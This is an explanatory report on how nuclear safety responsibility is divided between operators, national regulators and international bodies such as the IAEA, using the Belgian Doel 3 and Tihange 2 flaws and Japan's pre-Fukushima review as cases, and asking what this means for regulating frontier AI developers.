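# National responsibility and international standards in high-hazard safety regimes, and their use for frontier AI

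## Who is responsible for what in these safety regimes?

In nuclear power, aviation, shipping and a few other hazardous industries, governments divide safety work between national and international bodies. Each state makes laws for the companies under its jurisdiction, and licenses and inspects them. International organisations write common standards, and other states or visiting experts review how well each state applies them. Few of these organisations can punish a state that does not meet the standards. Nuclear power is perhaps the clearest example of this arrangement.

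The arrangement is also a candidate model for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, and its home state is the state with jurisdiction over it and its main activities. Only a few states are home to frontier developers, but serious harm from one of their models could affect people almost anywhere. The comparison should help show whether home states could remain responsible for regulating their own developers, with international standards and outside review as a check on those states, or whether that would leave everyone else dependent on a regulator they have no say over.

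### One fault, several duties

In June 2012 the Belgian company Electrabel used a new type of inspection on its Doel 3 reactor, near Antwerp, and found several thousand apparent flaws in the steel of the pressure vessel, which holds the reactor core. In September it found a smaller number in a vessel of identical design at Tihange 2. The discovery was serious because the plants' safety studies do not cover a failure of the pressure vessel. According to *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2013), a technical note by Belgium's regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), Electrabel decided to keep both reactors shut, with their cores unloaded, at least until it had analysed the flaws and submitted the results.

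Electrabel was exercising prime responsibility, the nuclear term for an operator's duty to make its own activity safe. The operator looks for faults, reports significant ones to the regulator, and has to show that the plant is fit to run. Electrabel brought in outside experts, wrote a safety case for each reactor, and concluded that both could restart immediately.

FANC did not agree. It put its own questions to national and international expert groups, and in January 2013 it found no reason to close the reactors permanently but too many open questions to let them run. Electrabel first had to test more steel containing the same kind of flaw, show that its ultrasound could detect steeply tilted flaws, and load-test both vessels under pressure without any crack starting or growing. FANC approved Electrabel's plan for this work in early February. FANC (2013) then reviewed the answers action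 by action with its technical partners, who watched material tests and carried out inspections during the load test. Some of the judgements were close. At Doel 3, nobody could rule out flaws behind two brackets that blocked the ultrasound, and the inspectors accepted Electrabel's argument that the brackets would also shield any flaws hidden there.

This second job is national responsibility, the duty of a state to make law, run a regulator and see that operators meet their duties. It continued after the restart. Nuclear Engineering International's *Ageing Belgian reactors continue to cause concern* reports that the reactors restarted in June 2013 and shut down again in March 2014, after further tests gave unexpected results. FANC authorised another restart in November 2015.

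Other countries had reasons besides fallout to care. Reuters' *Germany asks Belgium to take two nuclear reactors offline* (2016) reports that the Dutch firm that made the two vessels had also worked on reactors elsewhere. FANC nonetheless confined its findings to Doel 3 and Tihange 2, writing that the safety of any other reactor "remains within the jurisdiction of the competent national authorities". The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) recommended that its members check the vessels of every nuclear plant in Europe for similar flaws. But the second step of the check, a physical examination of the vessel, depended on whether the national regulator thought it necessary, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

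In April 2016 Germany went further and asked Belgium to take both reactors offline until experts had settled the remaining questions. FANC replied that its conclusions had not changed and that both reactors met international safety standards, EUobserver reported. Under the main nuclear safety treaty, Germany could question Belgium at the regular meetings of member states, request a special meeting, which needed majority approval, or consult Belgium about the disagreement at one of these meetings. None of these meetings could order a reactor shut. The German Federal Ministry for the Environment's press release on the request, *Nuclear safety experts advocate further tests on Tihange 2 and Doel 3* (2016), stated that the Belgian authorities were responsible for nuclear safety.

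The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body that writes nuclear safety standards and organises reviews. It could have sent experts if Belgium had invited them, but it had no power to shut down either reactor or to allow one to start.

### Two duties that share a phrase

Writers on these regimes often assign "primary responsibility" for safety to the state, and about as often to the operator, but they are describing different duties. States report on their civil nuclear power plants and review each other's reports under a treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). Its preamble places responsibility for nuclear safety on the state with jurisdiction over the installation, while Article 9 places *prime* responsibility on the licence holder.

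Article 9 of the Convention requires each state to ensure that prime responsibility rests with the licence holder, and to take appropriate steps to see that the licence holder meets it. Electrabel did not sign the Convention and has no direct obligations under it. Its duty comes from Belgian law. Until a state passes such a law, prime responsibility is a sound principle that nobody can enforce. This matters for new industries, where such laws may not exist yet.

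The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) sets out the same two duties separately, the operator's in Principle 1 and the government's in Principle 2. The operator cannot delegate its responsibility or escape it by running without a licence. If the operator is a branch of government, the regulator must be independent of that branch. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, wrote in his foreword to the agency's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) that each state bears full responsibility for the safety of its facilities, and that others can advise it but cannot relieve it of that responsibility.

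So neither party's responsibility reduces the other's. FANC's approval did not make Electrabel any less responsible, and a mistake by Electrabel would not have excused carelessness by FANC.

### Standards, reviews and penalties

Several instruments get called "international rules" or "international oversight", and they differ mainly in what happens to someone who falls short.

| Instrument | What it is | What follows a failure |
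|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty duty | An obligation that a state accepts by joining a treaty | Whatever the treaty provides, which may be very little |
| Binding technical standard | A detailed requirement that a law or agreement obliges someone to meet | A breach of that law or agreement |
| Reference standard | An international standard that states use as a yardstick but that no international body can impose on them | Nothing directly, though critics gain an argument |
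| Peer review | An examination by counterparts or outside experts | Findings, without penalties |
| Audit | A check against a fixed list of requirements by a body with a mandate to make it | Usually a score or a list of failures |
| Inspection with penalties | A check by an authority that can also punish | A fine, or a suspended or revoked licence |

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is legally binding but has almost no means of enforcement. States that join must have a licensing system, inspections, and a regulator that can suspend or revoke a licence and is separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. They must also report. But if two states disagree about whether one of them has met these obligations, Article 29 requires them only to consult at a meeting. Delattre (2011), in a set of IAEA training slides titled *Global Nuclear Safety Framework*, describes the treaty as relying on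 the parties' common interest in higher safety and not designed to secure compliance through control and sanction. Such a treaty is usually called an incentive convention. Despite this weakness, the Convention had 98 parties as of December 2025, according to the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*.

The technical detail is outside the treaty, in standards that the IAEA calls a "global reference". These bind the IAEA in its own work and bind states in operations that the IAEA assists. Otherwise, states may choose whether to adopt them. The same document can therefore be binding at one reactor and only a reference at another, and it can become binding if a regulator copies it into national rules. In FANC's answer to Germany, for example, a reference standard gave both sides a basis for argument, but FANC, Belgium's own regulator, judged whether Belgium's reactors met it.

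Washington's *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997) distinguishes two activities called "peer review". In one, people who run nuclear plants visit someone else's plant and examine its technical condition. In the other, governments examine each other's written reports under the Convention. Anyone who claims that peer review does or doesn't work should say which kind they mean.

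FANC's action-by-action check of Electrabel's answers looked much like an audit. Electrabel presumably took it seriously because FANC could refuse the restart.

### Neighbouring arrangements

The IAEA is better known for safeguards, its checks that nuclear material is not being used for weapons, which are legally separate from its safety work and much more intrusive. States conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA, mostly because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires it. These agreements let inspectors visit facilities, check records, monitor surveillance equipment and confirm stocks of fuel. Safety has no equivalent system. Washington explains the difference partly by history: governments saw early on that the diversion of enough material for a bomb would concern every country, but they considered safety a domestic matter until the accidents at Three Mile Island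 in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. A call for "an IAEA for AI" could therefore mean an institution modelled on the agency's safeguards or a very different one modelled on its safety work.

Governments have considered stronger international control of safety too. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, proposed a supranational authority that would own and manage all dangerous atomic activities and leave the harmless ones to states and companies. The United States took a version of it to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA's own rules of 1960 kept a little of the idea by allowing the agency to send safety inspectors to some of the projects it assisted, but it never sent any uninvited. In 1976 the agency rewrote the rules to refer to "safety missions", and Washington found that by 1997 it had not started one on its own initiative either.

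Pure industry self-regulation lies at the other extreme. Nuclear operators do have associations, such as the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review one another's plants, but these reviews supplement public regulation rather than replace it. The Belgian case suggests what a public regulator adds. Electrabel had outside experts and a safety case and, by its own account, was ready to restart its reactors in December 2012. If the decision had been Electrabel's alone, the reactors would presumably have restarted without the extra tests.

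### Why states keep the job

Legal power seems the best reason to make states responsible for safety. Only a state can make it a crime to run a reactor without a licence, send in inspectors and revoke the licence. The conditions set by FANC, Belgium's nuclear regulator, mattered because the operator, Electrabel, could not lawfully ignore them. An international regulator would need the state it was regulating to grant it those powers, and the state could presumably withdraw them.

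The argument from local knowledge is weaker than it first looks. Its defenders say, in Washington's summary, that safe operation depends on economic, industrial and legal conditions that differ from country to country. Plants also differ, and an operator can sometimes make up for an old design with better procedures, so a departure from the latest standard may be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another. These points are plausible, but FANC traced the flaws, most probably, to hydrogen trapped in the steel during manufacture, a problem that is not specific to Belgium. It relied heavily on foreign experts, whose knowledge was easy to bring in, while the ability to make Electrabel do the tests remained in Belgium.

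The IAEA's founding statute also requires it to respect "the sovereign rights of States", and governments have guarded those rights partly because safety is expensive. Remote sites and containment buildings can multiply the capital a plant needs. Countries also differ in how much risk they will accept for electricity. Belgium's seven reactors supplied about 55 percent of its power, so a foreign body that ordered some of them shut would have been making a decision about the country's energy supply without being accountable to anyone who lived there. When a plant cannot reach an acceptable level of safety, the Convention lets the state consider its energy situation and the social and economic effects in timing the shutdown.

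The last reason, fear of liability, gets less attention. In its early years the IAEA worried that if it took part in safety measures, it would be morally, and perhaps legally, liable for an accident. States have a similar but indirect worry because they fund the agency. If a government leaves supervision to its neighbour, the neighbour may also have to pay for an accident, and few governments want to pay for the failures of an operator they didn't choose.

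Washington also reports a cautious argument from critics of enforceable standards that states could agree on them only at the level of the lowest common denominator, which might undercut countries that already do better. If so, non-binding standards can be stricter than enforceable ones.

### Harm crosses borders, authority does not

None of this helps people downwind in other countries. Chernobyl was about 250 miles from what was then the nearest international border, and its fallout still spread far into Europe. Belgium's Tihange plant is 60 kilometres from Germany and its Doel plant about 130, according to AFP's *Germany asks Belgium to shut two old nuclear plants* (2016). Under the IAEA's principles, safety standards must protect people far from a plant as well as those nearby, but the government that makes the decisions answers only to its own voters. In December 2015 Belgium extended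 the lives of its oldest reactors to 2025 under a deal to preserve jobs and pay for cleaner energy. Belgians would get the jobs and the investment, but people in other countries would share the risk.

The Convention gives some special rights to an affected state, meaning one that can be harmed by an operator it does not regulate, but these rights did not fit Germany's problem. States must give neighbours the information they need for emergency planning and consult them about proposed plants. The duty to consult did not apply to Doel 3 and Tihange 2, which had been running for decades. A separate treaty requires early notification of an accident that may spread radiation abroad, but not of a flaw that has not yet caused one.

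It is much less clear that a German veto would have led to better decisions. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission, the expert body behind the request, had found no concrete sign that the safety margins were eroding, but could not confirm that the reactors fully met them. The Dutch government, relying on information from FANC, saw no reason to ask for any closure. Germany had decided after the Fukushima accident to give up nuclear power by 2022, and only weeks earlier it had asked France to shut a plant near the German border. There are usually several affected states, and each has its own politics.

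Germany achieved more through talks with Belgium. About two weeks before Germany made its request public, experts from the two countries met in a new joint working group, set up on the German minister's initiative. They supported more tests, and the Belgian side drafted the first proposals for them. Belgium did not have to go that far, and a less cooperative government could have listened and done nothing more.

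## How does the nuclear safety regime work?

The rules under which Belgium and Germany argued about the Doel 3 and Tihange 2 reactors took about fifteen years to assemble, and governments wrote most of them after an accident exposed a gap. The system centres on the Convention on Nuclear Safety and also includes the IAEA's technical standards, several kinds of plant visit, and a duty to warn other countries of a serious accident.

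### Two accidents and a treaty

On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open while the control room instruments showed it as closed. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant, and some of their actions made matters worse. Part of the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped. Valves had already stuck in the same way at Davis-Besse in Ohio and Beznau in Switzerland, where the operators had dealt with the problem in time. Stephen Burns, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes these events in *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018), a legal journal of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). The commission had received a report on Davis-Besse, but nobody at the commission had a clear duty to spot such problems and warn other plants, and it heard about Beznau only after the Three Mile Island accident.

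After the Three Mile Island accident, countries began sharing more safety information. OECD countries approved a common system for reporting incidents in 1981, and the IAEA extended it to its own members with nuclear power in 1983. The IAEA also started sending expert teams to plants whose governments requested them. But the accident did not lead directly to a treaty. The United States tried to start negotiations on emergency assistance, but only two sets of voluntary guidelines followed, in 1984 and 1985.

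On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test and released radioactive material for about ten days. Raised radiation readings in Sweden revealed the accident before the Soviet government had told anyone abroad. By the end of September governments had adopted two treaties, one on notifying other states of an accident and one on helping affected states deal with it. They put off the harder question of whether a treaty should set safety standards for nuclear plants. Burns explains in the NEA bulletin that a debate about standards could easily have turned into one about the defects of Soviet reactors and stalled everything else.

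Ships and aircraft were subject to binding international safety rules long before nuclear plants were. The NEA and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) attributes this to the fact that a nuclear plant stays inside one country. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, which made this a much weaker reason for leaving safety to that country alone. In September 1991 the IAEA's member states asked for work to begin on a safety convention, and experts met seven times between 1992 and 1994 to draft it. A conference of more than 80 countries adopted the text on 17 June 1994, eight years after the accident.

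### Why the treaty has no sanctions

States with few or no nuclear plants mostly wanted mandatory safety controls run by the IAEA. Regulators, nuclear technicians and states with large nuclear programmes preferred a treaty based on incentives. Washington reports that the two sides agreed that states' "enlightened self-interest" would be stronger than any outside control, because governments would want the approval of their peers. This theory suited the states that would otherwise have been controlled, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of it.

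A better argument for an incentive convention was that it would encourage countries to join early and improve their safety systems as members. The US State Department made this argument when the White House sent the treaty to the Senate in 1995. It was thinking especially of countries with older Soviet-designed reactors, which it considered more dangerous than newer designs. Those countries could presumably have stayed out of a treaty that threatened to close their plants. During the drafting, some states said they could not afford to shut reactors without compensation, and the negotiators softened the wording on closure to accommodate them. In the final text, a state *shall* make all reasonably practicable improvements to an existing plant as a matter of urgency, but if these are not enough, it only *should* carry out plans to shut the plant down.

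Countries also disagreed about money. Most developing countries and China considered technical assistance an essential part of the deal, while the major OECD countries did not want to be obliged to provide it. The Convention provides for safety-related technical cooperation "where appropriate".

The drafters also made sure that states without reactors could not bring the treaty into force by themselves. It needed 22 ratifications, including at least 17 from states with a reactor that had already run. It took effect in October 1996, and most of its obligations fell on countries with reactors to regulate. The NEA lists 98 current parties, 30 of which have at least one nuclear plant in operation.

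### What each state promises

The treaty's duties are in Articles 4 to 19, and all of them fall on the state. Article 4 requires the state to carry out the treaty through its own laws and administration. Article 5 requires it to report before each review meeting, and Article 6 requires it to review and upgrade existing plants.

Articles 7 to 9 assign responsibilities within the country. Article 7 requires licensing, inspection and enforcement, and Article 8 requires the state to give a regulator the authority, competence, money and staff to carry them out. The state must also take steps to separate the regulator's functions from those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, since officials whose job is to get reactors built have a reason to regulate them leniently. However, the Convention does not specify how separate the two bodies must be, for example whether they may report to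 the same minister. The IAEA has a similar conflict, because its statute gives it the job of both promoting nuclear energy and writing safety standards. Washington notes that the agency split its combined department for energy and safety in two around the beginning of 1996, after its members had adopted the separation rule for their own regulators.

The licence holder's prime responsibility under Article 9 would mean little without the later articles, which set out what a responsible operator needs and does. The state must ensure that each plant has enough money and trained staff throughout its life (Article 11), and that the operator reports significant incidents to the regulator in good time (Article 19). It must also have the plant's safety assessed before construction and repeatedly afterwards, under the regulator's authority (Article 14). Other articles cover the priority of safety,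 quality assurance, radiation doses, emergency plans and the choice of site. Article 18 requires defence in depth, meaning several levels of protection against a release, so that one failure is not enough to cause a disaster. Some of these provisions seem to respond to the Three Mile Island accident. For instance, Article 12 requires attention to the limits of human performance, and part of Article 19 requires operators to collect operating experience, act on it and share it.

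Article 7 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges a state to "establish and maintain" a legal framework, which other governments can check by asking to see the law. Articles 10 to 19 are looser. They each require a state to "take the appropriate steps", and the state itself makes the first judgement about what is appropriate. The convention sets no numerical standards, and even the radiation limits in Article 15 are those that each country has prescribed for itself.

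After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to make Article 18, on design and construction, stricter. In 2014 a two-thirds majority of the parties agreed to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which met in February 2015. Instead of amending the article, the parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, a set of principles for preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. The declaration is not legally binding, but the parties agreed to take account of its principles in the national reports they submit for review.

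The Convention covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, which excludes military and floating reactors. A treaty that defines its scope by existing technology will eventually face questions about what it covers. The Convention's definition reflects the technology of 1994, and in April 2026 the parties agreed that they needed to discuss which of the new reactor types now under development should count as nuclear installations.

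### The IAEA's standards

The IAEA publishes the technical detail in three tiers. *Safety Fundamentals* state the objectives and principles of protection. *Safety Requirements* set out what must be done to meet them in a particular activity, and *Safety Guides* recommend ways to do it. In 2006, the NEA and IAEA counted about 70 standards in the series, with more in preparation. The series had replaced an older one of over 200 publications.

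The tiers also differ in who has to approve them. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of member states, has to approve Fundamentals and Requirements, while the Director General can issue Guides on his own authority. Governments therefore keep direct control over any text that contains the word "must", and the agency has more freedom to give advice.

The standards bind a state in projects that the IAEA assists, but Washington found that the agency had little leverage once it had delivered the help. National law has mattered more, because many states have based their own legislation on the standards. The Convention also turned general advice into treaty duties for every state that joined, since many of its obligations come from the principles in a 1993 IAEA safety publication.

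The more detailed standards still affect a state that has not adopted them. Washington writes that such a state is supposed to explain at a review meeting how its own rules protect people at least as well as the standards would. The burden is therefore on the state to justify its departure, although nobody can rule that its explanation is inadequate.

The standards have probably been most useful to countries new to nuclear power. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, many in the field came to think that the IAEA's guidelines helped these countries but were of little use to those with long experience. Experienced countries needed information about what was going wrong in plants elsewhere, which the reporting system and the reviews were meant to provide.

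### One review cycle

The parties meet in Vienna for two weeks, normally every three years, and preparation begins long before each meeting. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) gives the general calendar, and the *Summary Report* (2026) by the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety gives the dates for the most recent round.

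| Time before the meeting | What the parties do | Date in the 2026 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 19 months | Choose officers and form country groups | 5 September 2024 |
| 7.5 months | Submit national reports | 1 September 2025 |
| 4 months | Submit written questions on each other's reports | 15 December 2025 |
| 1 month | Answer the questions | 16 March 2026 |
| 0 | Hold the review meeting | 13–24 April 2026 |

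The national regulator is supposed to write the report, with help from the plants' licence holders. It covers the whole national programme, article by article, and has to make sense without the earlier reports. A country with no plants, existing or planned, can send a short report, mainly about its laws, its regulator and its preparations for an accident elsewhere. Writing the report is also meant to make a government review its own arrangements on a fixed schedule. This takes a lot of work, and before the first meeting, in 1999, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that preparing for it could cost the United States as much as $1.1 million.

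Any party can put questions to any other. The parties submitted 5,481 written questions for the 2026 meeting. They answered 5,246 on time and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered. For each country group, a coordinator sorts the questions by article and looks for common themes, and a rapporteur drafts a country review report on each member and circulates it two weeks before the meeting. Neither may work on the group that contains their own country.

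In 2026 the 98 parties divided into seven groups of about 14. Each group included countries with large nuclear programmes, small programmes and no plants. Each group had five days, which would have meant nearly three countries a day if every party had attended. A delegation presents its report, responds to the main written questions and takes more from the floor. Parties from other groups can join the discussion if they sent questions on that report, and otherwise they may only watch. An affected state such as Germany can therefore question a neighbour's regulator directly, in front of other regulators, even if the two countries are in different groups.

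The group then settles the country review report. In 2026 the seven groups together identified 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges (roughly, difficulties that a country still has to deal with) and 57 suggestions (proposed improvements). These totals give an idea of the scale of the exercise, but they are not much use for comparing countries, because the parties noticed that different groups had applied different methods despite a common checklist.

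Consensus and confidentiality soften the result. Each group agrees its reports by consensus, and the country under review is a full member of its group, so it has a good chance of blocking wording it cannot accept. The guidelines partly offset this by requiring the report to include points of disagreement. The debates are secret, and only the parties can read the country review reports. The IAEA publishes the national reports 90 days after the meeting unless a country objects to the release of its own. The usual justification for secrecy is that regulators speak more frankly in private, which is plausible, but it means the public can read a government's own account without seeing its peers' conclusions.

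At the final plenary session each rapporteur presents the group's findings country by country, and every party can reply. The parties then adopt a summary report, again by consensus, and this one is public. It mostly covers problems that countries share. In 2026 these included ageing workforces, extreme weather, unreliable supply chains and the use of AI in nuclear work. On AI, the parties wanted prime responsibility for safety to remain with the operating organisations. The parties were very discreet about individual countries. They recorded that "one Contracting Party" could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation through armed conflict. The only indication that this was the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine is the abbreviation ZNPP in a footnote about the resulting disagreement.

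The next national report has to describe what the country has done about its challenges and suggestions. Some parties do not send a report or attend, but a state that takes part has to explain its actions to much the same audience three years later, in this case from 9 to 20 April 2029.

### Missions by invitation

Under the Convention, officials mostly examine documents. Foreign experts review a plant on site only if its government asks them to. The IAEA's best-known service for such reviews is the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART), which began in 1982. Demand rose sharply after Chernobyl. The agency carried out 13 missions between 1983 and 1986, then 10 in 1987 alone.

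Washington described the review procedure as it stood in 1997. After a government requested a review, the IAEA held a preparatory meeting with the regulator and the plant's managers, and one of its staff recruited the team. A typical team had ten to twelve outside experts from plants, electricity companies and regulators, each with at least ten years in the field, and some IAEA staff to keep the reviews consistent. No state had ever refused a nominee. The pool of suitable people was so small that most of them knew or knew of one another, which probably made it easier for plants to accept criticism but might also have made the experts reluctant to give it.

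IAEA review missions lasted between one and three weeks. The experts read plant documents, watched and interviewed staff, and compared what they found with IAEA standards and their own experience. They wrote notes every day and discussed them with the operators at the end. The final report, with its recommendations, went to the national authorities. The team also recorded good practices that other plants might copy. Occasionally a team advised that it would be unwise to keep a reactor running without improvements, but the state still made the decision.

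The agency also made follow-up visits, and from January 1991 it kept the results in a database with those of the original missions. One critic, Jack Barkenbus, argued that the IAEA should refuse to begin a review unless the state promised to let the team return in a year or two to check what had changed. That condition would have given the agency some leverage while the state still wanted a review, but it risked making states stop asking for them. Some already complained about the burden of hosting a team, which included translating documents into English and, for industrial countries, paying the full cost.

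The IAEA ran similar services for other subjects, including research reactors and national radiation protection services. The treaty review now covers some of their findings. For the 2026 meeting, states had to report how they had responded to problems identified by international review missions and by earlier meetings. Other governments can therefore ask about a recommendation that began as private advice to one government.

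### Operators reviewing operators

Nuclear companies have their own reviewers, who do not need a government's invitation. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which wrote what it called standards of excellence and began inspecting and evaluating its members against them. Burns calls this "a measure of self-policing" in the NEA bulletin. Members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) also review one another's plants.

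Nuclear companies open their plants to others in the same business, and the title of J. V. Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests why. A careful operator can lose its business through the carelessness of one it has never dealt with, so it has a selfish reason to want that operator inspected. The public does not distinguish very carefully between one company's reactors and another's. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, Sweden held a referendum in 1980, then froze its nuclear programme and planned to phase out its existing reactors. The Netherlands dropped its plans for two new reactors after the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union, although Western regulators would never have licensed that type of reactor.

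This also explains why some operators became less hostile to outside regulation. Washington reports that many in the industry believed public opposition would continue to stifle it until governments could offer credible assurances of safety. Private reviews could make plants safer, but companies still needed a regulator to convince the public that the plants were safe.

### Telling other countries

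The duty to warn other states comes from the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Governments negotiated it in a few months in 1986, and it came into force on 27 October, six months after Chernobyl. Fifty-one countries signed it and its companion treaty on emergency assistance within hours of their adoption. Political shock explains some of this speed, but negotiators also took much of the content from the voluntary guidelines of 1984 and 1985, which had seemed a disappointing result of the diplomacy after Three Mile Island.

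A state has to notify others when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border. The release must also be one that, in the IAEA's summary, "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Chernobyl would have met all of these conditions within hours.

Little radioactivity escaped at Three Mile Island, and none of the consequences reached another country. But for several days experts could not rule out a hydrogen explosion in the reactor vessel. Had the present treaty been in force, the United States would have had to decide during that uncertainty whether a release that mattered abroad was likely. A cautious government would have notified its neighbours, but a defensive one could have waited for better information and defended the delay afterwards.

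Critics have complained about this freedom. Carlton Stoiber, a former head of international affairs at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote that the two 1986 treaties were full of "weasel words" that let each state decide what to do and what to tell others. The loose wording was also one reason governments could agree so quickly.

The IAEA has since filled some of the gap in practice. It set up an Incident and Emergency Centre that takes notifications and requests for help around the clock and deals with events outside the strict terms of the treaties. Since 1989 it has also kept an operations manual on how states and international organisations should pass on information in an emergency. Neither arrangement helps until someone in the country where the accident happened decides to make contact or, as in 1986, a detector in another country picks up the radiation.

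## Has peer review made nuclear power safer?

Severe accidents are too rare for the accident record to show whether peer review has made nuclear power safer. Before the Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in 1996, the world's nuclear plants had accumulated roughly 8,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and two famous accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They have since accumulated about 13,000 more reactor-years, with one accident on that scale, at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The earlier rate would have produced about three. But if accidents happen at random, there was still about a one-in-six chance of one or none without any improvement in safety. And if safety did improve, that would be partly due to better designs, new national rules and the industry's own inspections.

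Comparing countries doesn't help much either. By the end of 2009 Japan had hosted only five of the IAEA's plant missions for its 54 reactors, against 21 in France, which had 58. The United States had hosted six for its 104 reactors, fewer per reactor than Japan, so Japan's low count is hard to read as a warning sign. Most of the evidence therefore measures safety only indirectly, such as by whether regulators changed, whether governments acted on advice, and whether they took part.

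### What the parties think

In late 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent a web questionnaire to the 64 parties for which the Convention was then in force, asking what they thought of the treaty. It promised not to identify anyone's answers. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010), 32 parties, or half, completed the questionnaire, and 19 of those had nuclear plants. The parties that answered were similar to those that didn't in region, EU membership and number of reactors. GAO also interviewed representatives of 17 parties, eight of which had not completed the survey.

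Nearly all the respondents considered the Convention very or somewhat useful for safety, at home and worldwide. They most often credited the duty to have proper nuclear laws and an independent regulator, and the duty to write a national report every three years. Some interviewees gave examples. Representatives of China and Pakistan said the Convention had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent and effective. After contacts made at review meetings, Russia and Finland were developing a way for their plant operators to communicate. The result was fairly modest in the United States, which agreed, after questions about its 2008 report, to discuss stricter radiation protection standards with state governments and licence holders.

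All of this is self-assessment by governments that had chosen to join the treaty. Many of the answers presumably came from officials who attended its meetings and were unlikely to call them useless. GAO published its report in April 2010, eleven months before the Fukushima accident. Japan must have been among the respondents, because they ran 404 of the world's 437 reactors and Japan had more than the remaining 33.

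Half the respondents said that the lack of performance metrics limited the Convention's usefulness. GAO agreed and pointed out that the World Association of Nuclear Operators already publishes figures in 11 areas, including unplanned automatic shutdowns. It recommended that the State Department encourage parties to include such figures in their national reports. The department generally agreed but warned that it might be hard to find metrics that were meaningful across so many countries. These figures also mostly measure ordinary reliability, and a plant can go for years without an unplanned shutdown even if its sea wall is too low.

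IAEA officials also told GAO that states implement a high proportion of the recommendations from review missions. An implementation rate is better evidence than opinion, but it gives trivial and vital recommendations equal weight, which is a problem, as the Japanese case shows.

### Japan's review in 2007

The IAEA reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), less than four years before the Fukushima accident. It used the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which sends senior regulators to examine another country's nuclear laws and regulator, whereas an OSART mission examines a plant. Ten experts from nine countries, led by the head of the French regulator, visited NISA in Tokyo from 25 to 30 June 2007. They had Japan's self-assessment and the results of a preparatory visit in February. They interviewed staff, observed an inspection and visited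 the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

The mission's report, IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), is mostly favourable. It found a comprehensive legal framework and called Japan's habit of improving it after incidents "highly commendable". It also praised NISA's detailed licensing guidance, its investigations of major events and its programme for managing relations with industry and the public. Its high-priority advice was to clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that double-checked NISA's licensing work, and to plan for future staffing. It also said NISA should pay more attention to human error and organisation, because it had concentrated on hardware.

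Japan asked the review team to cover only nuclear power plants and to leave out radiation protection. All eight areas of review were about how the regulator was set up and did its work, and none involved reassessing the hazards of a particular site, such as how high a tsunami might be. Even so, the team noticed several things that seemed much more important after 2011.

| What the team noticed in 2007 | What it asked Japan to do |
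|---|---|
| NISA was attached to an energy agency that also promoted nuclear power | It judged NISA "effectively independent" and suggested that the law could show this more clearly |
| The law did not cover accidents worse than those a plant was designed for, and operators prepared for them voluntarily | It suggested that NISA continue to develop its approach |
| Events at foreign plants had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan | It recommended that NISA use inspection and enforcement to make operators learn from them |
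| Staff changed jobs every two or three years | It suggested that NISA consider different patterns, particularly for senior managers |

In a review of this kind, a suggestion is weaker than a recommendation. The review made only suggestions about independence and severe accidents, the two subjects that turned out to matter most.

The IAEA offers follow-up missions, but Japan did not ask for one before the accident. Morimoto and Sawada complained in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (2021), a commentary first published in Japanese in 2011, that Japan had still not applied for one and that the original review had been too limited. Other governments and the public got little help in making up for the missing follow-up. Japan posted its national report for the Convention's 2005 review meeting on the IAEA's public website, but not its report for the 2008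 meeting, the first after the mission.

### Did the review miss the weakness, or did Japan ignore it?

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside power supply, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors lost cooling and their cores melted.

Morimoto and Sawada, nuclear specialists, explain that a 1977 Japanese guide required plants to cope with a station blackout, the loss of both outside and emergency power, for about 30 minutes. The United States introduced a stricter rule in 1988, after which all its plants could last more than four hours. Japanese officials also discussed a longer period, but they considered the country's grid very reliable and left preparation for longer blackouts to the power companies. Morimoto and Sawada hold the regulator mainly responsible for the accident. They also blame the lack of any regular review of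 old guides and of any formal way to consider dissenting views, which some experts reportedly held about the tsunami risk. But they concede that a formal rule on long blackouts might not have prevented the accident.

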